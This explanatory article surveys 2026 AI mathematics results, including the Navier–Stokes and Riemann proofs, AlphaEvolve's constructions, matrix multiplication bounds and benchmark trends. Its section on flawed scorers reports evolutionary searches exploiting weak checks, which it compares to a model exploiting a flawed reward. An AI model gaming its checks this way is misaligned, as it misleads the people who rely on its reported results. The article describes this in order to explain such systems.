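The fluid's energy stays finite throughout because the fast region shrinks. A ball of fluid with radius r and speed v has kinetic energy roughly proportional to v²r³. If v grows like 1/r as the ball shrinks, the energy is proportional to r, so it falls towards zero while the speed goes to infinity.

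At first sight, the outside force seems to make the problem trivial. One could choose any velocity that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for f:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p.

But the force found this way will normally blow up too, and the problem requires a smooth one. In the shrinking-ball example, each term on the right grows like 1/r³, so when the radius has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, each term is about a million times as large as it was. The terms have to cancel so precisely that what remains is smooth. OpenAI's vortex is more complicated than a ball, and it describes this cancellation as the technical challenge.

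The theorem leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, which is the question in A and B. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed on 20 November 2026 that a fluid can, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls their result stronger than OpenAI's.

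### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave the groups different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove A or B and others C or D, so the staff did not have to guess which answer was right.

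The staff also set some problems that they thought would be easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscosity term. Nearly 100 agents worked on this problem for about 50 hours and produced a proof that an Euler fluid can break down with no outside force. The proof didn't settle the Navier–Stokes problem, because viscosity might still have prevented the breakdown.

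The Euler result led the staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof into the agents' prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received a prompt containing ideas from other groups.

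That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its result on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents launched. If the Euler agents began at the same time as the others, the Navier–Stokes proof came about 38 hours after the Euler proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rates as significantly less capable than the internal model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

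The agents in the Navier–Stokes work sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens, including their working, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. The total is about 70 times what Hilbert, the recursive prover, used per problem on PutnamBench, though the cost of a token differs between models.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's outside estimate, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), is $15 million for the 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote across all the problems, at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million of that. Willison's figures may differ from what OpenAI spent, because the public price includes a margin, the internal model may cost more to run, and the estimate leaves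 out the text that the agents read.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions seem right. OpenAI says the ideas in the follow-up prompts came from the agents, but people decided which problem deserved more compute, and which results to share and when. They also acted on the rumour, which suggested that problems of this kind were within reach. OpenAI hasn't reported a run without the pooling or the Euler proof, so outsiders can't tell how much either helped.

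On the day of the announcement, the proof had passed a Lean check, which gave mathematicians confidence in it, but Quanta Magazine reported that it was still subject to further scrutiny.

### What the Riemann proof states

Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, the other large result of the autumn, had one specialist guiding the model from beginning to end. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

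ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to all complex numbers except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

The connection with primes is easiest to see through the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log p for each power of a prime p up to a number X. Up to 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum is 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. For large X, the sum is close to X. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the sum differs from X by at most a constant times √X (log X)², which is close to the smallest error possible.

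Alpöge also wrote that his method proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and that he expects the method to extend further with more time. The generalised hypothesis is the same claim for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The certificate that two Lean organisations issued on 21 November covers the original hypothesis, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

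### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Almost everything known about how the proof came about comes from a four-page note that Alpöge posted on his website on 20 November. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis that comes down to counting the solutions of a polynomial equation in a finite number system. In outline, he built an auxiliary function with a multiple zero at every solution. For example, x² has a double zero at 0, and x³ has a triple zero there. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a double zero twice, a triple zero three times and so on. If there are N solutions and each is a zero of multiplicity m, then mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m. With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there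 can be at most 100 solutions.

Mathematicians show that a zero is multiple by checking that derivatives are zero there too. The original Riemann hypothesis concerns ordinary whole numbers, which have no derivatives, so Alpöge needed a substitute for multiplicity.

By Alpöge's account, he had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" version of the problem, then steered Claude towards a similar setting in the real problem. This led them to consider theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetric functions, called automorphic forms, from one group of symmetries to another. They planned to apply many theta lifts in a row, each imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a von Mangoldt sum up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

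It is less clear who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude only with the length. But in the passage that thezvi quotes, Alpöge wrote that the earlier ideas "led us to examine" such chains.

The length of the collaboration is also uncertain. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* gives it as about six weeks, which fits the note's timeline of 6 October to 16 November. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) treats 6 October as the start of Alpöge's serious work and dates the breakthrough to 15 November, when he combined several methods. But thezvi reads the 6 October entry as OpenAI's announcement that day of a result about "Stepanov determinants". If thezvi is right, the timeline starts with a result from a competitor's model and doesn't show when Alpöge began.

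This is thin evidence for how to divide the credit, because it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. In a footnote, he warned that his description of Claude's part relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to the Hindustan Times. Still, much of what he says goes against his own interest. A mathematician who wanted the credit would have little reason to exaggerate how far the model's work exceeded his understanding, though his employer could benefit from that claim.

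### Seventeen million lines in place of a paper

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, by HeadTopics's count, but no proof in prose. The code is more than eight times as long as Mathlib was in October 2025. He at first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages and be unreadable, and many news outlets repeated the figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, he wrote on 23 November that it had been a joke and that he had never meant to publish such a text.

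The size of the Lean code may also be a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty. Alpöge admitted that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He expects much of the material to turn out to be unnecessary and the argument to become much simpler. He had meant to clean up the code first but found this harder than he expected. When a model writes Lean until the kernel accepts the result, there is no particular reason for the code to be short. A human author who plans to publish only code also has less reason than usual to shorten it.

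OpenAI published a prose proof with its Lean version, and could describe the vortex and the cancellation to the public in a few sentences. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, outsiders have code that they can check and a few hints about how the proof works. In early December, IBTimes Australia reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had said no human yet fully understands the proof.

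### How the two runs compare with a single prompt

Some results need less attention than this. On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 results, and Quanta Magazine reports that a simple prompt to a model produced almost all of them. They included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of the zeta function stay some fixed distance away from the line where the real part is 1. Although a simple prompt requires little human input, the system may still have used many tokens or agents.

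Anthropic's work on the zeta function in August followed a single request. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Anthropic describes that progress as an unintended by-product of the request. According to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, a coordinating copy of Claude launched other copies sixty times.

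Anthropic also published the transcript of one of these copies in *How the one-half result was found*. The coordinator briefed the copy without human involvement, asking it to develop a particular idea for limiting where the zeros can lie. The copy worked for three hours and 34 minutes and made 53 tool calls. It found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the coordinator hadn't suggested and claimed a result. The transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, but neither of the two larger runs has a public record this detailed.

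| | Zeta function, August | Navier–Stokes, September | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human guidance | An initial request; a copy of Claude briefed the others | Staff chose problems, moved agents and pooled ideas | A specialist steered the work throughout |
| Parallel work | 60 launches of agents | About 10,000 agents at once in the successful group | Not disclosed |
| Time | About 3.5 hours for the published agent | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | About six weeks, by most readings |
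| Output tokens | Not in the published transcript | About 130 billion | Not disclosed |
| Published result | Paper, Lean proof, accounts of the search | Prose proof and Lean proof | Four-page note and Lean proof |

Nobody has published a comparison that changes only the model, only the amount of compute or only the human direction. It is therefore unclear whether a simple prompt is enough for moderately hard problems while the hardest ones need either a specialist or thousands of agents. The quasi-Riemann results fit this pattern, since a simple prompt produced the weaker theorem and weeks of guidance produced the full one. But the two efforts used different companies' models, and the second may have built on the first. The Navier–Stokes run combined a new model, a large amount of compute and human direction, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

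Outsiders can recheck both proofs because the Lean files are public, but they can't repeat either search. OpenAI used an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude, and the same outlet later reported that the version was internal. Even with the right model, a repeat would now be hard to interpret, because a model exposed to the published proof, or a summary of it, may reproduce the main idea without finding it independently.

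### What neither laboratory has disclosed

Neither company has published a success rate. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. The other problems and the Euler work account for more than half of the tokens. OpenAI has not reported how many groups failed on Navier–Stokes, or whether a second run would succeed. There is no public count of the approaches that Alpöge and Claude abandoned on the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers who built h1 could report its success rate on Erdős problems because they had run it many times.

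The full records of the searches are also unavailable. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts but did not include them in its post. Its 2.7 million messages would be the best evidence of where each idea came from. Alpöge's conversations with Claude would show the same for the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and did not make Alpöge available for interviews.

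Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained how it trained the model it used. OpenAI does not say in its post whether its agents had a trained critic like DeepSeek's or only reviewed one another's messages. It does concede that it is unlikely but possible that data derived from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models. The published write-and-criticise loops are therefore the best available guide to how such systems work, but the two companies may have run something different.

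OpenAI has given the number of tokens, agents and hours used for the Navier–Stokes proof, along with a rough cost. Anthropic and Alpöge have given none of these figures for the Riemann proof, so it could have cost far less or far more.

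## How do AI systems search for constructions and algorithms?

A proof either works or fails, but some constructions are better than others, and a program can often score them. A search can therefore start with a poor construction and use the scores to improve it gradually.

### Evolving programs

The conventional way to search for a construction is local search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a graph on 50 vertices that should have as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. A computer starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if it raises the graph's score. Eventually no single change raises the score, and the search gets stuck, often well short of the best graph.

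Evolutionary program search changes a program that builds the graph, instead of the graph itself. A language model rewrites programs, a scorer ranks them, the model rewrites the best ones, and the cycle repeats. The best graph in this example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly symmetric and can be described by a short program. The mediocre graphs where a local search gets stuck usually can't be, so a search through short programs tends to avoid them.

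Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, used this method on the cap set problem. Take all lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find a large one. The 256 lists that use only 0 and 1 form a cap set, because two digits can never be "all different" among three lists. Larger ones exist, and FunSearch looked for them as follows:

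1. **Seed program.** A person writes a program that goes through all 6,561 lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. At first, every list has the same priority.
2. **Prompt.** The system picks a few of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. **Mutation.** The model writes a new version. In FunSearch it rewrites only the function that sets the priorities.
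4. **Scoring.** The system runs the new program and counts the lists in its cap set. It discards programs that crash, take too long or return an invalid set.
5. **Selection.** Programs that pass go into a database, and the next prompt draws on the high scorers.

If the system kept only the top scorers, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two remedies, island models and MAP-Elites. Island models evolve several populations of programs separately. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if one of them scores badly overall.

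FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. To check it, a program takes each of the 130,816 pairs of lists, works out the one list that would complete a line with them, and confirms that this list is not in the set. The check doesn't show that 512 is the maximum.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce its developers' comparison of the two systems, which includes these differences:

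| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Language model calls | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small ones; larger ones didn't help | Benefits from the strongest available |
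| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that search for a construction, an approach Georgiev and colleagues call search mode. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the object it returns. A single slow call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore broadly tend to score best early on, while later programs make fine adjustments, and the final result may come from a chain of quite different programs.

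The user has to supply a description of the problem, a seed program and a scorer. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining what they asked for, because they discovered some of their requirements only when they saw its solutions.

The method also works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, although the two systems did not run on equal budgets.

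### The 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some were already solved, so the team could check whether the system would find a known optimum. They report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. They add that experts using conventional methods could probably have made some of the same improvements. AlphaEvolve's advantage was speed, since preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average.

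The results on Kakeya sets are typical of the improvements. Take three-dimensional space with coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. For primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms, so the gain is only in the remainder.

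The team scored each program on many large primes at once to get a formula that worked for infinitely many primes. Google's Deep Think, a reasoning system, then derived the formula and proved it, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Advice made a large difference, so the results measure the person and the system together. On a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve at first missed the best known size by a wide margin. When the team ran it again and told it only that sets of that size were possible, it eventually found several. It also did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt.

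On one problem about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself, a search that spent a few dollars on calls to a small model beat the published bound. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, but its tokens cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much. On the harder Nikodym problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They don't recommend it for problems that need a new idea.

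### When the scorer is wrong

An evolutionary search can exploit a flawed scorer, just as a model in training can exploit a flawed reward. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the scorer tested only certain points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

Suppose the scorer tests whether f(x) is positive at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. f(x) = cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, since a faster oscillation can pass that test too. A sound scorer needs a limit on how much the function can change between neighbouring points, or an exact proof that it stays positive.

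A correct scorer can also guide the search poorly. One of the 67 problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would be accurate but would give no credit for cylinders that almost touch. The team instead used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful. Some scorers also drew the search towards trivial solutions, which the team had to rule out.

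### Strassen's seven products

Matrix multiplication is a good example of how these methods compare, because researchers have used nearly all of them on it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2-by-2 matrices, one combines the rows of the first with the columns of the second:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | ae + bg | af + bh |
| **Row 2** | ce + dg | cf + dh |

Here the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The school method uses eight products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

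- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four entries of the answer are then

- ae + bg = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
- af + bh = p₃ + p₅
- ce + dg = p₂ + p₄
- cf + dh = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

For example, p₃ + p₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

The formulas don't use the rule that xy = yx, so the letters can stand for matrices as well as numbers. To multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, we can cut each into four 2-by-2 blocks and apply the formulas to the blocks. That takes seven block products of seven ordinary products each, or 49 in all. For n-by-n matrices with n = 2^k, repeating this k times takes 7^k products, which equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The school method takes n³. For n = 1,024, Strassen's method uses 282 million products and the school method uses 1.07 billion.

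The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, describes how the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n. It is the smallest exponent that algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to. Strassen showed that ω is at most 2.807. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries.

### Searching for fewer products

In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which looked for formulas like Strassen's by playing a game. The rule for multiplying matrices of a given size can be written as a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor. Each product in a formula corresponds to a simple tensor, and the formula is correct if these simple tensors add up to the full one. AlphaTensor started from the full tensor, subtracted one simple tensor per move and tried to reach zero in as few moves as possible. It learned to play by reinforcement learning.

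AlphaTensor found a formula for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 products, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a formula with 48 products that works for complex numbers, and so for real numbers too. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the products numerically.

Saving one product in 49 lowers the exponent only slightly, from Strassen's 2.807 to log₄ 48, or about 2.792. A saving at another size may not improve on Strassen's exponent at all. The best known formula for 3-by-3 matrices uses 23 products instead of 27, but its exponent is log₃ 23, or about 2.854. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) lowers this to 2.843 by reusing structure between levels of the recursion, but that is still higher than Strassen's.

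The best bounds on ω were already far lower and came from another approach, the laser method. It starts with a tensor that can be computed efficiently but isn't itself a matrix multiplication. One combines many copies of this tensor and shows that the result contains many large matrix multiplications, which must then be efficient to compute as well. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* that every improvement of the previous 40 years relied on this method.

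The method's bound on ω depends on many parameters. Any choice that satisfies the constraints proves an upper bound, so researchers can use any optimiser, provided they check the final numbers rigorously. Dupont and colleagues took the method one level deeper, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, lowered the bound by 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve improve the optimiser, which brought the bound down to 2.371177. The total improvement was very small, at 0.000162, and AlphaEvolve contributed about two-fifths of it.

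| Date | Method | ω is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's seven products | 2.8074 |
| 1990 | Laser method | 2.3755 |
| 2023 | Laser method, refined | 2.371866 |
| 2024 | Laser method, refined | 2.371552 |
| 2025 | Laser method, refined | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | The same, with new optimisers and AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, from polynomial multiplication | 2.258 |
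| October 2026 | OpenAI, from polynomial multiplication | 2.25 |

### OpenAI's bound of 9/4

The last two steps in the table came from a new idea. OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4, dated 2 October, starts from polynomial multiplication, where large savings are easy to get. The school method uses k² products to multiply two polynomials with k coefficients each. Evaluating both at 2k − 1 points, multiplying the values and reconstructing the answer takes only 2k − 1. The proof transfers savings of this kind to matrix multiplication. It lowered the bound by 0.121, roughly 750 times as much as the August paper. In the same month, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) improved the laser-method bound by another 0.000018.

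This fits Georgiev and colleagues' conclusion about evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve tuned an existing human method, while OpenAI's model replaced it. But this is only one comparison between systems from different companies, and OpenAI's model may have used far more compute.

According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the 13-page argument proves that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it doesn't contain one. It does this by bounding every point of the asymptotic spectrum, a collection of measures that together determine how much computation a tensor requires at very large sizes.

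Other papers soon filled this gap. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that works like Strassen's. It uses a formula that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r products, for some fixed v, and then applies that formula to blocks of larger matrices. The formula can be chosen so that log_v r is as close to 9/4 as desired. A formula for 16-by-16 matrices with 512 products would give exactly 9/4, while Strassen's method needs 2,401 products at that size. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves the same bound for every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. OpenAI had proved it for the complex numbers. These separate proofs had firmly established the upper bound by the end of October 2026.

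### The claim that 9/4 is exact

On 24 November OpenAI claimed that ω can't be lower than 9/4 either, which would settle its value. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity, was surprised that anyone could prove any lower bound above 2, as Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

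A lower bound has to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so searching for examples can't prove it. OpenAI's proof uses a different task, checking whether a list contains repeated items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could combine many such checks into a circuit small enough to contradict a lower bound on circuit size, which the paper also derives. That bound may be an important result in itself, and researchers had not confirmed it by early December, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

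The November claim is less secure than the October one. OpenAI has published Lean files that cover the exponent but not everything in the paper. Kasanmascheff cites a search on 26 November that found no published assessment of the proof by outside mathematicians. The November claim also contradicts mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun's September claim that ω = 2 over every field.

### Why real hardware doesn't get faster

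The exponent describes growth for very large n and leaves out the constant in front. If one follows Strassen's method all the way down to single numbers and counts additions as well, it needs 7n^2.807 − 6n² operations, against 2n³ − n² for the school method. Among powers of two, it wins only from n = 1,024. (In practice, people switch to the school method for small blocks, which makes it useful earlier.)

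Algorithms with exponents near 9/4 may have far larger constants. If the constant were a million, such an algorithm would become faster than the school method only at n of about 40 million, when each matrix has 1.6 quadrillion entries. *What the Machine Invented* quotes OpenAI's proof as giving "no competitive finite matrix size". IT之家 notes in *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) that real speed also depends on memory access, parallel work and chip design.

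Even if the November claim is right, it wouldn't speed up any algorithm, because it only sets a minimum number of multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n-by-n matrices. For every n from 2 up, the claimed minimum is n^2.25/2, rounded up, which at practical sizes is far below what known algorithms use. It is 12 for 4-by-4 matrices, where the best known formula for complex numbers needs 48, and about 3 million for n = 1,024, where Strassen's algorithm needs 282 million.

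### Gains in Google's own computing

AlphaEvolve sped up matrix multiplication at Google by changing how the chips carry it out. Training Gemini depends on a matrix multiplication routine that cuts large matrices into pieces that fit the chip's memory, and AlphaEvolve found better rules for cutting them. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the routine became 23 per cent faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent. If 23 per cent is the gain in speed, the routine's running time fell by about 19 per cent, so it must have accounted for roughly 5 per cent of training time.

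AlphaEvolve made a larger saving in scheduling, the assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which no other job can use. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that ranks the machines for each job, and a simulator based on past workloads scored it. According to Google DeepMind, the function recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it had been in use for more than a year when the result was reported.

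A gain of about half a per cent is worth a lot at Google's scale, but outsiders can't check these figures because the workloads are private. Both gains make existing methods more efficient. It is harder to tell whether this kind of search can find new methods for AI research.

### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

Some constructions are easy to check, but a search for them gets little indication of whether it is getting closer. An equation such as y² = x³ − 2 defines an elliptic curve. Mathematicians look for its rational points, whose coordinates are both whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent there meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), another rational point, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its rational points in this way, apart from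 at most finitely many. This curve has rank 1.

Nobody knows whether the rank of an elliptic curve can be arbitrarily large, so mathematicians collect examples of high rank. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. That record stood until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. They searched a family of curves that all have rank at least 17 for members with extra points, and found one with 12 more, according to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve* (2024).

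Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with an internal version of Claude, set two records for the rank of an elliptic curve. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) dates their curve of rank at least 30 to 20 August 2026 and the one of rank at least 31 to 23 August. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* prints the fairly simple prompt, which requires the curve's five coefficients and 30 independent points in a fixed file format so that a program could check the answer.

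By 17 October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li held the record of 32, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians. The post doesn't mention whether they used AI. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the curve with its 32 points.

On 19 November Quanta Magazine reported on this race under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The record had risen by three in about two months, after rising by one in 18 years. But Claude's rapid progress did not continue to 32. Three people reached 32, and two of them had held the record before.

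Searching for elliptic curves of high rank is poorly suited to gradual improvement. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, so a small change to a record curve's coefficients will usually destroy nearly all of its rank. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes performed poorly when it had no smooth score to improve. Elkies and Klagsbrun avoided this difficulty in 2024 by starting from a family of curves that guaranteed 17 of their record curve's 29 independent points, but finding such a family takes theory. A new record, however high, would not prove that ranks are unbounded.

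## How fast have benchmark and competition scores risen?

A new record or theorem shows what one system did once, so researchers also track progress over time with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known solutions. On several mathematics benchmarks, the best score has risen from a few per cent to at or near 100 per cent in about two years.

### What the tests measure

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems, requires only a final answer, often a number or a formula, which a program compares with the correct one. The International Mathematical Olympiad and First Proof, a test made of small results from unpublished research, require proofs in prose, which experts mark. miniF2F and PutnamBench, two sets of mostly competition problems, require formal proofs in Lean.

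A system asked to add up the first thousand odd numbers may guess from the first few sums (1, 4, 9 and 16) that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and answer 1,000,000. That would earn full marks on a test that grades only final answers, but very little on one that grades proofs. A Lean test also requires the whole argument, and a system that has the right argument can still fail by citing the wrong theorem from Mathlib.

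For this reason, a score on one test can't be converted into a score on another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath in September 2026 but solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October, even though both tests consist of research-level mathematics. Tests also differ in their number of problems, so one more solved problem adds 17 percentage points to an olympiad score but only 0.15 to a PutnamBench score.

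| Test | Date | Best score | Attempt budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244 test problems, Lean proof) | August 2024 | 63.5% | Tree search, many thousands of attempts |
| | July 2025 | 99.6% | Many rounds of repair |
| PutnamBench (Lean proof) | July 2024 | 1 of 640 | Varied between systems |
| | December 2025 | 637 of 672 | About $54 per solved problem |
| | August 2026 | 672 of 672 | About $74 per problem, at most $1,469 |
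| Mathematical Olympiad (6 new problems a year) | 2024, Lean and geometry programs | 28 of 42 | Up to three days per problem |
| | 2025, prose | 35 of 42 | Nine hours in all, compute undisclosed |
| | 2026 | 42 of 42, by two companies' own accounts | – |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (final answer) | November 2024 | Under 2% | Token limit per problem |
| | December 2025 | 40%, by OpenAI's account | Set by OpenAI |
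| FrontierMath Tier 4 (final answer) | July 2025 | About 5% | Token limit per problem |
| | January 2026 | 31% | One run on the ChatGPT website |
| | September 2026, corrected set | 97.6% | Standard limit of 1 million tokens per problem |

### Formal proof

miniF2F contains 488 problems, half of them reserved for testing. They come from a collection called MATH and from competitions up to the olympiad, according to Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, who later made PutnamBench. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 63.5 per cent of the test problems in August 2024. A year later Seed-Prover proved 99.6 per cent, or all but one.

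PutnamBench is harder. Its problems come from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the median score is typically zero out of 120. When the benchmark appeared in July 2024, the systems its makers tried proved only one of the 640 Lean problems between them. George Tsoukalas reported this in the Lean community's chat and warned that some of the formal statements were probably wrong.

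Logical Intelligence later took the lead with its prover Aleph. The company's *Aleph prover* reports 637 of 672 problems solved as of 22 December 2025, when the previous best was 462 of 660. Two weeks later the company reported 668, and the last four problems were not solved until August.

The perfect score in the final run depended heavily on the budget. Logical Intelligence allowed $100 per problem, restarted the failures with $300 and then $1,000, and gave the last few another $500. The average cost per problem was about 70 times that of h1, the simple loop described earlier, which solved 598. The two systems may use different models, so the hardest problems may not account for the whole difference.

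Aleph also had the original English problems, and it found that the Lean version didn't match in 28 cases, about 4 per cent of the benchmark. The company's staff checked the corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all.

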